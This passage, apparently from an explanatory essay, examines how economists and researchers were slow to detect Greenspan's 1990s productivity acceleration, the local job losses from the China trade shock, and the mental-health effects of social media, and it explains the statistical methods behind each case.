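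He asked his staff to break down the figures by industry. Two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, found that productivity had apparently been falling for many years in a number of service industries. These businesses were unlikely to have become steadily less efficient while buying so many computers. More likely, statisticians were underestimating their output, which is difficult to define for a law firm or a hospital. Output was easier to measure in large companies outside finance, and their productivity had grown much faster.

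The Fed left its main interest rate at 5.25% in September 1996 and raised it only once in 1997, by a quarter of a point. Unemployment kept falling, to about 4% in 2000, without a large rise in inflation.

Official estimates moved closer to his view in October 1999, when the government's national accountants began to count business spending on software as investment. This raised measured growth in output and productivity. Even so, David wrote in January 2000 that the optimists among academic economists still thought it too early to tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

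Greenspan was right roughly three years before the forecasters were, but his evidence was weaker than the outcome suggests. The service-industry figures showed that productivity growth was probably higher than reported, but not that it had increased, because statisticians might have underestimated services just as badly in the 1980s. His case for an acceleration rested mainly on profits and prices, and low inflation had other causes. A strong dollar made imports cheaper, oil prices fell in 1997 and 1998, and health costs were rising more slowly. Even if he had been wrong about productivity, these conditions would have let him keep interest rates low for some time without much inflation.

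In the 1970s, productivity growth slowed, and forecasters took years to accept it, as Edge, Laubach and Williams also found. Policymakers who trusted the old trend overestimated how much the economy could produce, which contributed to inflation. A central banker who had explained away the weak productivity figures of 1975, as Greenspan did those of 1996, would have made that error worse.

Still, his success was not all luck. He compared figures from different sources and found that they could not all be right, which is a sound way to look for errors. His decision was also easy to reverse, since the Fed could have raised interest rates within weeks if inflation had picked up. His larger claim has held up less well, because faster productivity growth lasted about ten years, which is short for a once-in-a-century event.

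### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

Commentators are again looking for signs of a new technology in the productivity figures. In August 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, saw an "emerging structural shift" in two years of data and named early effects of AI as one possible cause. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked an earlier jump to heavy business investment in AI. But this investment can raise output simply because companies are building data centres, so it does not show that people who use AI produce more per hour.

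Quarterly productivity figures are very noisy. investingLive's *US labor costs preliminary for Q2 1.6% versus 1.5% estimate* (2025) reported that productivity fell at an annual rate of 1.8% in the first quarter of 2025, but warned that tariffs were distorting the data. Two quarters later, productivity was growing at about 5%. Revisions add to the uncertainty.

| Quarter | First estimate | A later estimate |
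|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Some of these revisions changed only the estimates of hours worked. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the figures, lowered those estimates for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. The output figures stayed the same, so measured productivity rose.

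The latest estimate of US labour productivity growth, for the third quarter of 2026, is 3.6% (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). This is probably too low, because twenty days after the estimate was published the government raised its figure for GDP growth in the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026).

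Revisions cannot fill every gap in the data. A 43-day US government shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed the third-quarter productivity figures by two months, according to The Productivity Institute. It also stopped the October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month.

Comparisons over a full year are steadier, but they still depend on which quarters they include. In May 2026 The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported a revival in productivity growth, to 2.9% over four quarters. One quarter later the figure was 2.2%, mainly because the strong second quarter of 2025 had dropped out of the comparison.

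The detection formula can test whether any of this is a change of trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives average growth of 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, which can serve as the old average. The table shows how high average growth must be to pass the 5% threshold, again assuming an illustrative standard deviation of 3 points.

| Period | Quarters | Measured growth a year | Growth needed to pass the threshold |
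|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 27 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Start of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 11 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 4 | 2.1% | 4.0% |

None of the three passes the test. The second comes close, and it may pass after the March 2026 revision, since the 2.7% comes from an earlier analysis, Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. But Batten began the period in 2023 because growth picked up then, and choosing a starting date that way raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. The result also depends on which old average is used. Growth since 2019 is ordinary compared with the 2.1% a year that American productivity has averaged since 1947.

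Even a clear change of trend would not reveal its cause, and the data needed to connect it with AI are patchy. The American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the government's most comprehensive business survey takes a year or more to produce finished data, and that its questions about AI changed repeatedly between 2018 and 2024. Household surveys record people's occupations but little about their employers, while business surveys generally do the reverse. Researchers therefore struggle to check whether productivity rose most where people were using AI.

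The figures do make a very large effect unlikely. If AI had raised productivity growth by 3 points a year since the start of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, the test would almost certainly have detected it by the third quarter of 2026. An effect that large could have stayed hidden only if something else had held growth down by nearly as much, or if an enormous amount of investment of the kind behind the J-curve had gone unrecorded. If AI had added 1 point a year, as much as the whole acceleration of the 1990s, the test would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it over the same 15 quarters.

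## Globalization: how national averages hid local losses

A national figure can be accurate and still hide a large change if most places gain a little while a few lose a lot. As imports from China grew in the 1990s and 2000s, economists looked for harm from trade mainly in national wages and found little, but few looked at the towns whose factories competed with those imports.

### How an average hides a loss

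A hypothetical country has 100 towns with 10,000 jobs each. Over several years, five towns lose 2,000 jobs each and the other 95 gain 200 each. The losses total 10,000 jobs and the gains 19,000, so national employment rises by 9,000, or 0.9%. That looks like ordinary growth, yet five towns have each lost a fifth of their jobs. The median is even more misleading, because the median town has gained 2%.

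The national total would be a fair summary if people who lost jobs in the five towns could easily take new ones in the other 95. Economists' models often assumed they could. But growth elsewhere does little for laid-off workers if moving is costly or the new jobs require skills they lack.

### Why Chinese imports surged

Technology and policy both contributed. Shipping containers had existed for decades, but Krugman's *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization* (2019) points out that businesses took time to realise they could move the labour-intensive parts of production overseas. Cheaper telephone and data links also made distant factories easier to manage.

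The largest policy change was China's move from central planning towards a market economy. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) describe how more than 150 million workers left the countryside for the cities, while Chinese industries gained access to foreign technology and multinational companies set up in the country.

American tariff policy toward China changed less than many people remember. Since 1980 the United States had charged China the same low tariffs as most other trading partners, but these rates had to be renewed every year. A law passed in 2000 made them permanent, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its members. The permanent status removed the risk that American tariffs would suddenly rise, but it did not lower them.

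Imports from China had already grown from $26 billion in 1991 to $122 billion in 2000, and they reached $330 billion in 2007 (all in 2007 prices). The Cato Institute's *The “China Shock” Demystified* cites an estimate that greater certainty about tariffs accounted for about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. If that is right, a different vote in 2000 would have slowed the surge but not prevented it.

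### The consensus of the 1990s

American incomes became more unequal in the 1980s, while manufactured imports from poorer countries were rising. According to trade theory, the imports could have contributed to the inequality. When a rich country imports clothes instead of making them, it needs fewer of the less-educated workers who used to make them, and their wages may fall even as national income rises.

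To measure this effect, economists estimated what wages would have been without the imports. In the early 1990s, manufactured imports from developing countries were worth only about 2% of rich countries' GDP, so most economists concluded that this trade had changed the relative wages of more- and less-educated workers, but only modestly.

By 2000 economists largely agreed that new technology, which favoured skilled workers, was the main cause of rising inequality. In *The 1990s trade and wages debate in retrospect*, Adrian Wood (2018) argues that they had little direct evidence for this and had settled on technology mostly because they doubted that trade was large enough to be the main cause.

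Krugman, who helped form the consensus, later identified two errors in it. The studies of the mid-1990s used data from a few years earlier, just before trade surged. Manufactured exports from developing countries have since roughly tripled as a share of the world economy. The second error, which Krugman calls "a major mistake", was to study how trade affected broad classes of workers, such as everyone without a college education, when the harm fell on particular industries and communities.

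Newer data would have corrected the estimate of trade's effect on national wages, but would not have revealed what was happening in a furniture-making town, because nobody had designed the studies to measure local effects. Krugman still thinks the original estimates were probably right for the years they covered.

Krugman adds that the models left out trade imbalances. If exports rise along with imports, workers who lose jobs in one industry may find work in another that sells abroad. But American exports to China rose far less than imports from it. He estimates that the growing trade deficit explains more than half of the roughly 20% fall in manufacturing employment between 1997 and 2005.

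### Those who expected worse

Some economists had disagreed with the consensus from the start. In a 1994 book, Wood argued that trade with poorer countries was a main reason demand for less-skilled workers had fallen in rich countries. Dani Rodrik warned in *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997) that employers could now replace many workers with people abroad, which weakened those workers' bargaining position and could turn them against open trade.

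Wood was right that trade would matter more than his colleagues expected, but he does not claim to have foreseen the local losses. He writes that neither side fully understood globalization. The standard theory assumed that workers could move freely within a country, so economists forgot that particular places often bear most of the losses from trade.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) lists several findings from before the surge in imports. Import competition had displaced workers in exposed industries and regions. People who lost their jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn less permanently, and people with little education seldom left a place when its economy declined. Together these findings implied that a sudden rise in imports would do lasting local damage, but few economists combined them.

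Some members of Congress expected large losses too. In the House debate of 2000, Bill Pascrell of New Jersey predicted that permanent trade status for China would eliminate 872,000 American jobs over ten years. His figure is close to some later estimates, but he was forecasting the effect of one law, while the later studies estimated job losses from import growth of any cause.

Bombardini, Li and Trebbi (2023), in *Did US Politicians Expect the China Shock?*, used House votes on China's trade status to infer what members knew. For every year from 1990 to 2001, the votes were consistent with members knowing enough to predict at least 55% of the variation in the coming shock to their districts, though this does not prove that they knew that much.

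Whatever members of Congress knew about the losses their districts faced had little influence on how they voted. A member whose district faced a large shock (at the 75th percentile) was only 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to support China's status than one whose district faced a small shock (at the 25th). The same comparison for ideology gives a gap of 13 to 17 points. In simulations, perfect information would not have changed overall support much, but giving more weight to the losses in members' districts would have overturned the legislation. Better forecasts alone would therefore probably not have changed the outcome.

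Wood thinks the economists' consensus made this indifference easier. Blaming technology was comfortable because nobody expected workers to smash computers. Blaming trade would have raised the threat of protectionism and might have pushed governments to do more for the people who were losing out.

### Comparing places instead of classes of worker

Autor and colleagues changed economists' minds with a study that divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. They tested whether zones that faced more competition from China between 1990 and 2007 did worse than other zones.

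They measured exposure by assigning each zone a share of the growth in imports, according to the industries in which its people worked:

*Exposure of zone i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ*

Here *Lᵢⱼ* is the number of people in zone *i* who work in industry *j*, *Lⱼ* is the number who do so nationally, *ΔMⱼ* is the rise in American imports of that industry's products from China, and *Lᵢ* is the total number of workers in the zone. The symbol Σⱼ means the shares are added up over all industries.

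Suppose a zone has 50,000 workers, and 2,000 of them make furniture, out of 400,000 furniture workers nationwide. The zone has 0.5% of the country's furniture workers, so if furniture imports from China rise by $10 billion, its share of the increase is $50 million, an exposure of $1,000 per worker. Another zone of the same size has 2,000 people making something that China does not export. Its exposure is zero, although it has just as many factory jobs. Comparing the two zones can therefore separate the effect of competition from China from the general decline of manufacturing.

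American furniture imports might rise because Americans are buying more furniture of every kind, which would also help American furniture makers. A simple comparison would then understate the harm from imports.

The three economists therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that predicts exposure but should not affect local jobs in any other way. They chose the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Denmark. If Chinese factories get better at making furniture, they will sell more of it in both Denmark and America, but a rise in American demand should not increase Danish imports. The economists then used only the part of each zone's exposure that the eight countries' imports from China predicted, which more than tripled the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs.

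The table shows the estimated effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade. From 2000 to 2007, that was roughly the difference between a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th.

| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Working-age people employed in manufacturing | −0.60 percentage points |
| Working-age people employed elsewhere | −0.18 points (not statistically significant) |
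| Working-age people unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Working-age people neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly earnings | −0.8% |

Other local employers did not absorb the workers factories laid off, and the economists found no clear sign that people moved away. The employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points among people without any college education and by 0.42 points among those with some. Most people who stopped working also stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate understated the job losses.

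Government records captured part of the harm without linking it to trade. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance supports workers who lose their jobs to imports. In exposed zones, spending on disability benefits rose by more than thirty times as much as spending on this programme. An official who counted only trade-related claims would have seen a small part of the cost.

The economists discussed weaknesses in their method. If rich countries all wanted more of the same products at once, it would understate the harm. A more serious problem is that automation may have weakened labour-intensive industries in every rich country and so opened their markets to China. The economists could not rule this out, but they thought that factors specific to China mattered more, because productivity was growing about twice as fast in Chinese manufacturing as in American manufacturing. They also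 found no clear decline in factory jobs during the 1970s or 1980s in the zones that later faced the most competition.

### From local gaps to a national total

Comparing places shows how much worse exposed places did than others, but not how many jobs the country lost. In the example of the 100 towns, each of the five losing towns ends up 2,200 jobs behind each of the others, and that gap is consistent with different national losses. If every town would have gained 200 jobs without the imports, the imports left the country with 11,000 fewer jobs. If every town would have gained only 90, the imports left the five towns with 10,450 fewer jobs and the other 95 with 10,450 more, so the net national loss was zero.

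Any national total from such a study therefore depends on an assumption about the less exposed places. In 2013 Autor, Dorn and Hanson assumed that imports had not created jobs there. On that basis, imports from China explained 44% of the fall in the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing between 1990 and 2007. The figure fell to 21%, or about 1.5 million jobs, when they counted only the import growth that came from changes in China.

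These two figures are easy to confuse. The Cato Institute's essay pairs a loss of 982,000 jobs with the larger estimate for 2000–2007, 55% of the decline. In the study, that number of jobs corresponds to the cautious estimate for those years, 26%.

In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate total national job losses by comparing industries as well as places. They also traced losses along supply chains, since an iron mine, for example, may lose its main customer when a steel mill closes.

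| What the estimate includes | Jobs lost, 1999–2011 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs lost directly to Chinese imports | 560,000 |
| All manufacturing jobs, including losses passed along supply chains | 985,000 |
| Jobs in the whole economy, including losses passed along supply chains | 1.98 million |
| Jobs in the whole economy, estimated by comparing commuting zones | 2.4 million |

The direct losses amount to about a tenth of the 5.8 million manufacturing jobs that disappeared in those years. The most commonly quoted figure, 2 million or more, includes many jobs outside manufacturing. It also depends on the assumption that workers and money did not move into new industries elsewhere in the country. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for such a shift within commuting zones and found no robust evidence of one.

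### Places recovered, but many workers did not

Import competition from China stopped intensifying around 2010. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that areas exposed to it still had lower employment rates and income per person in 2019.

By 2025 the economists could follow individual workers through linked census and payroll records. The table compares a zone with one whose exposure was one standard deviation lower. The first three rows are percentages of the working-age population in 2000.

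| Difference in the change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | Just over −1 |

Exposed places ended up with more jobs than they would otherwise have had, but a smaller share of their people worked because their populations also grew. Most of the new jobs were in health care, education, shops and restaurants, and many paid less than factory work. According to *Places versus People*, young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs filled most of them, and few former factory workers moved into them. Former factory workers were also less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another area.

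A local average can therefore hide losses too. If one of the five towns regains its 2,000 jobs but newcomers and school-leavers take 1,800 of them, employment there will have fully recovered, even though most of the people who lost their jobs have not found new ones in the town. *We Warned About the First China Shock* (Autor and Hanson, 2025) mentions Martinsville, Virginia, once known for sweatshirts, and High Point, North Carolina, once known for furniture. Places like these are growing again, mostly in low-wage industries, but their former factory workers have not recovered.

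### How long recognition took

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | American imports from China more than quadruple |
| By 2000 | Most economists agree that trade has only a modest effect on wages |
| 2000–2001 | Congress makes China's trade status permanent, and China joins the WTO |
| 2000–2007 | American manufacturing employment falls by about 19% |
| About 2010 | The shock stops intensifying |
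| 2012 | Autor, Dorn and Hanson circulate *The China Syndrome* as a working paper |
| 2016 | Economists publish national estimates of about 2 million lost jobs |
| 2019 | Krugman publishes his account of what the consensus missed |

The recognition lag was eleven years counting from China's entry into the WTO to the 2012 working paper, or about twenty counting from the early 1990s, when imports began to rise quickly. Economists recognised the local damage only after the shock had stopped growing, when it was too late to slow the change or help people before they lost their jobs.

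Some of this delay was unavoidable, because the 2013 study used a 2006–2008 survey for its final year and could hardly have appeared much before 2009. But the United States publishes trade figures and county employment counts every year, so a rougher comparison would have been possible in the mid-2000s. By 2006, economists had shown that factories facing imports from low-wage countries grew more slowly and were more likely to close, but they had not yet shown that the surrounding towns failed to recover.

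People in those towns knew about the closures long before economists measured them, but they could not see how many other places were in the same position. Economists had the data to find out but were studying national wages.

### How large was the national loss?

Critics of the China shock studies mostly dispute the national total of jobs lost. In 2025 the economists James Heckman and Hanming Fang argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that trade with China had mainly moved jobs from one region to another, and that automation had reduced manufacturing employment more than trade had. They accept that exposed communities lost many factory jobs and that most of the displaced workers did not move away, according to AEI's *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It* (2025).

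Several studies support the view that jobs moved. The Cato Institute, which favours free trade, cites one which found that new service jobs in other regions offset the lost factory jobs. Jobs can also move within a firm, as when a manufacturer closes its plant and hires designers at its headquarters. In another model, China accounts for only 15% of the job losses between 2000 and 2007. A further paper reanalysed the 2013 data with a method intended to be more robust, and found that they no longer supported the conclusion that imports had substantially reduced manufacturing employment.

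Autor, Dorn and Hanson did look for this movement of jobs. In *The China Shock* (2016), a review of the evidence up to that time, they wrote that offsetting gains had "yet to materialize". Their later data show such gains in exposed places after 2010. The critics were therefore partly right that new jobs would replace the old ones, but the new jobs took about a decade to appear and mostly went to people other than those who had lost work.

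In Equitable Growth's *Globalization* (2018), Brad DeLong doubts that the shock did much harm to the United States as a whole before the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that Chinese exporters had to spend or invest their dollars somewhere, and that much of the money returned to the United States and paid for things like housing construction, which employed similar workers. This could be true even if the local studies are correct, because a construction boom in one state does not show up as a gain in a furniture town in another.

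DeLong also thinks it is misleading to focus on the number of factory jobs, which held steady in the 1990s and then fell sharply. Manufacturing's share of all employment had been falling steadily for decades, mostly because of technology. The figures from 2013 partly support him. The share of working-age Americans in manufacturing fell by about 0.21 percentage points a year in the 1990s and 0.29 points a year from 2000 to 2007. The decline sped up by nearly 40%, but this was a much smaller change than the one in the raw number of jobs.

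Automation and imports may both have reduced factory employment. In the 2013 study, zones with more routine work, which computers and machines can do more easily, also lost more factory jobs, but allowing for this barely changed the estimated effect of imports. The case for automation rested partly on the growth in manufacturing output that Houseman and colleagues traced to computers. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the persistence paper, questioned how much of the overall manufacturing decline the shock could explain, but added that this did not detract from the paper's main subject, the lasting damage to the most exposed communities.

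Other countries' experience suggests that imports from China need not reduce employment everywhere. Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China as it grew, lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States and Britain. In Japan, areas whose industries faced rapid growth in Chinese imports gained jobs, because local factories used many of the imports as components and exports were growing.

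Consumers also gained from lower prices, saving $411,000 for every manufacturing job lost to Chinese competition, according to one estimate that the Cato Institute cites. Those savings were spread across the country, whereas the losses fell on a small number of workers. In 2021, Autor, Dorn and Hanson allowed for lower prices and found that 82 of the 722 commuting zones, with 6.3% of the population, were still worse off on average. They call this "a substantial fraction" of zones, while the Cato Institute stresses how few people live in them.

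Hanson said in 2021 that nothing in the paper challenged the idea that free trade raises GDP, and that the question was how to prevent "concentrated pockets of hardship". Economists still disagree about how many jobs the country lost overall and how much of manufacturing's long decline to blame on China. Few now dispute that some places and workers suffered large and lasting losses, which the studies of the 1990s could not have detected.

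## Social media: why its effects are hard to separate from everything else

Economists could measure the harm from Chinese imports by comparing towns that made competing goods, such as furniture, with towns that did not. Few such comparisons are possible for social media, because teenagers almost everywhere took it up within a few years of one another. Researchers have therefore had to look for people who got access slightly later, or who were willing to give it up for a while.

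The most disputed question is whether social media has harmed adolescents' mental health. Felton (2026) describes in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* how suicide, self-harm and self-reported depression have risen among American teenagers since 2012. Hospitals changed how they code self-harm, but a substantial rise remains even after researchers allow for this. Most of the argument is therefore about what caused the rise rather than whether it happened.

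### Why simple comparisons fail

A study for the Australian government found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). The other 4% make a poor control group because they may have unusually strict parents or few friends to talk to online, and either could affect their mental health.

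Smartphones spread at the same time as social media platforms. A teenager who got a phone in 2012 also got games, videos and group chats in bed, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of Instagram from those of lost sleep. Other things were changing too. Felton thinks economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers' mental health, and notes that teenage suicide began to rise around 2008, before most teenagers had a smartphone.

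Researchers have also measured social media use badly. Many early studies asked about "screentime" without distinguishing between activities, as *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* points out, and most relied on teenagers' own estimates of their hours. Random errors in those estimates make real associations look weaker. If half of the variation in reported hours is error, a true correlation of 0.14 will look like 0.10. But if depressed teenagers overestimate their use more than others do, the survey will exaggerate the association.

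Social media also kept changing while researchers studied it. In 2005 Facebook was a website where students looked at one another's profiles on a computer. By 2020 many teenagers were using their phones to watch short videos picked for them by an algorithm. A careful study takes years to run and publish, and by then the platforms people use may barely resemble the ones it covered.

### What large surveys can show

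In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys covering about 355,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they combine and which background factors they adjust for. Orben and Przybylski analysed the data in many of these ways so that their result would not depend on any single choice. More technology use was associated with slightly lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between adolescents (a correlation of about −0.06).

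Other researchers find a more alarming association. *The Case Against Social Media*, a summary of the evidence in social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, cites a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Depression was roughly twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for under an hour. Among girls, it was 2.65 times as common.

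Both findings can be true. Suppose there are 10,000 teenagers, of whom 1,000 are heavy users. If 200 of the heavy users are depressed (20%) and 900 of the other 9,000 are (10%), heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed. Yet heavy use explains less than 1% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. If the platforms caused the whole difference, they would have raised the overall depression rate from 10% to 11%.

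Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch also object that many surveys combine different technologies and groups of people. Orben and Przybylski, for example, studied digital technology in general, and an average over all technologies and both sexes could hide a stronger link between social media and depression in girls.

Neither kind of survey shows what caused what, because being unhappy may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Studies that follow the same people over time help a little because they show which came first. According to After Babel, heavier use tends to predict later depression, and in one large American dataset earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. The *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), which the UK Government commissioned from 14 British academics, found that such results varied from study to study.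 A third factor, such as trouble at home, could also cause both heavier use and depression.

Surveys have a less obvious weakness because they explain differences between people. If a platform lowered every teenager's well-being by the same amount, including that of the few who never used it, a survey comparing heavy and light users would not detect the harm.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

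Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, admitted other colleges in stages, and opened to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, used this staggered rollout to compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

Suppose the share of students reporting depression rises from 10% to 13% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 10% to 11% at one that doesn't. The method assumes that one point of the first college's rise would have happened anyway, as it did at the second, and attributes the other two points to Facebook. Using data from many colleges, the three economists estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

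This design has a large advantage over a survey. Facebook reached a whole college at once, so the estimate includes the effect on students who never joined but whose friends did. However, the estimate is reliable only if students at the early and later colleges would otherwise have followed similar trends. Facebook favoured selective colleges at first, and if stress at those colleges was rising faster for other reasons, the method would wrongly attribute that rise to Facebook. The comparison also ends once every college has access, so it cannot measure effects that build up over ten years. Finally, it covers only young adults using a website that had no endless feed of videos.

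Natural experiments with broadband cover more people and a later period. After Babel reports that mental health worsened as high-speed internet spread through Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, especially among young women and girls. But broadband also gave people access to everything else online, so these studies are better evidence about the internet than about social media.

### Paying people to leave

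Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited American adults who used Facebook and were willing to leave it for four weeks for about $100, then paid a randomly chosen group to do so. Leaving Facebook freed up about an hour a day and improved people's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

The trial chose at random who would quit Facebook, which solves the problem of unhappy people choosing to use it more, but it had other limits. It left out the people who valued Facebook most, because they wanted more money to quit than it offered. Participants knew whether they had quit, and someone who expects to feel better may report feeling better. The subjects were adults, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old.

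The estimate nearly matches the one from the colleges, but the college study measured what happened when a new network reached a whole student body, while this one measured what happened when a few people temporarily left an established network.

Many similar trials followed, and a 2025 review combined 32 of them, most lasting a week or two. After Babel describes the drop in depression and anxiety that the review found as "substantial", but Felton lists the same review among the evidence that critics cite to show that the effects are small. The UK study found no experiments that reduced social media use among healthy adolescents, the group at the centre of the dispute, and concluded that knowledge of cause and effect "remains poor".

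Felton points out that quitting may not reverse the effects of joining. A girl who has used Instagram for two years may have formed a habit of comparing herself with other people, and three weeks away won't necessarily break it. The ideal trial would follow children who had never used social media and keep some of them off it for years.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Most trials assume that what happens to one subject does not affect another. Statisticians call such an effect interference. Vaccines are an example, because your risk of infection depends partly on whether your neighbours are vaccinated.

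Imagine a school where every pupil would have a well-being score of 60 if a certain social media platform did not exist. Using the platform lowers a pupil's score by 4 points, say through lost sleep. Staying off it also lowers the score by up to 4 points, because a pupil whose friends are all on the platform misses out on their plans and jokes. If *s* is the share of other pupils who use it, a user scores 56 and a non-user scores 60 − 4*s*.

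| Other pupils on the platform | Score if a pupil stays | Score if the pupil leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 75% | 56 | 57 | 1 |
| 50% | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| None | 56 | 60 | 4 |

If researchers removed one pupil from the platform in each of 500 such schools, they would find no benefit, however carefully they ran the trial. If they removed everyone in half of the schools, they would find a benefit of 4 points. If being left out lowered a pupil's score by 5 points instead of 4, researchers running the first trial would conclude that quitting was harmful, although everyone would still gain 4 points by leaving together.

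Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues looked for such traps among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, students wanted to be paid to quit alone but would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, quit. Felton calls this evidence compelling. Similarly, nearly half of the young adults in a poll cited by After Babel wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never existed. However, such wishes are not a measure of depression.

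Exclusion is only one way that other people's use could affect someone who quits. Her friends may show posts to her on their phones, or their low mood may spread to her. The news she reads may also be gloomier if editors have learned that gloomy stories get shared.

Interference can also make a trial overestimate the benefits of quitting. Suppose pupils use the platform to arrange football matches. One pupil who quits will still hear about the matches from friends, but if the whole school quits, there may be fewer matches. The small trial would not measure that loss, so it would overestimate the benefits of a ban.

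### Why observational studies and trials disagree

Observational studies often suggest that social media does harm, while randomised trials tend to find small or mixed effects. Randomisation removes many other explanations, but Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that favouring the trials can be a mistake when the question concerns a whole society.

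A Facebook experiment showed some American users a message saying which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and about 280,000 more among those users' friends, so counting only the people who saw it would have missed over four-fifths of the effect.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also discuss hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause is removed. If long-time users of a language app stopped for a week, they would forget hardly any vocabulary, so the break would not show how much the app had taught them. In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, switching people from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithmic feed changed their political opinions, but switching others in the opposite direction had no detectable effect.

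Experiments can also mislead if they end too soon. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so researchers who stopped a trial at that point might wrongly conclude that smoking is better than quitting.

For these reasons, Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect trials to underestimate the effects of social media more often than they overestimate them. A weak result in a small trial therefore does not rule out a large effect on society, though their argument is not evidence of one. Like the productivity J-curve, the argument can be used to explain away almost any disappointing figure, so it needs to be tested separately.

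One test is to randomise whole groups. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) described how to do this on a network, by giving the same version of a product to clusters of connected people. Technology companies have long used such methods to test new features. But academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have randomised individuals when studying effects on society.

Trials that randomise whole schools need more people than trials that randomise individuals, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3,100 people if researchers assign them individually. If they assign whole schools of 200 pupils, and 2% of the variation in mental health lies between schools, they need about five times as many people, in nearly 80 schools.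 Researchers at Cambridge have begun a trial that randomises groups of teenagers.

### The dispute in 2026

In a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, Haidt and Rausch present the case against social media platforms as an imaginary trial. They ask whether social media is a safe product for children and, separately, whether it has harmed whole populations. A product can injure some users without changing any national statistic, so evidence that social media is unsafe for children does not establish that it has harmed whole populations.

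The evidence cited on safety includes testimony from young people, parents and doctors, along with internal company documents that emerged in lawsuits. Much of it concerns sexual extortion, bullying and other direct harms. Individual cases of these harms, such as a stranger blackmailing a child on Snapchat, can be established without data on national trends.

They then argue that social media has so many users that these harms must add up to millions of cases a year. That may well be true, but a count of harms is not an estimate of the net effect on mental health, which depends on what would have happened without social media. Some of the bullying would have happened at school instead, and some teenagers find friends or support online that they would otherwise lack.

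Sophie Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski argue for caution in another chapter of the same report. According to *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, they argue that the measured effects are often small and inconsistent and that platforms differ too much to share a single effect. They doubt that the present evidence justifies sweeping laws. The psychologist Candice Odgers suggested in *Nature* in 2024 that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more or differently, rather than becoming troubled because of it.

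In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai, Przybylski and colleagues (2025) go further and refer to a "misunderstanding of social media harms". They worry that research on children and AI will repeat the same errors.

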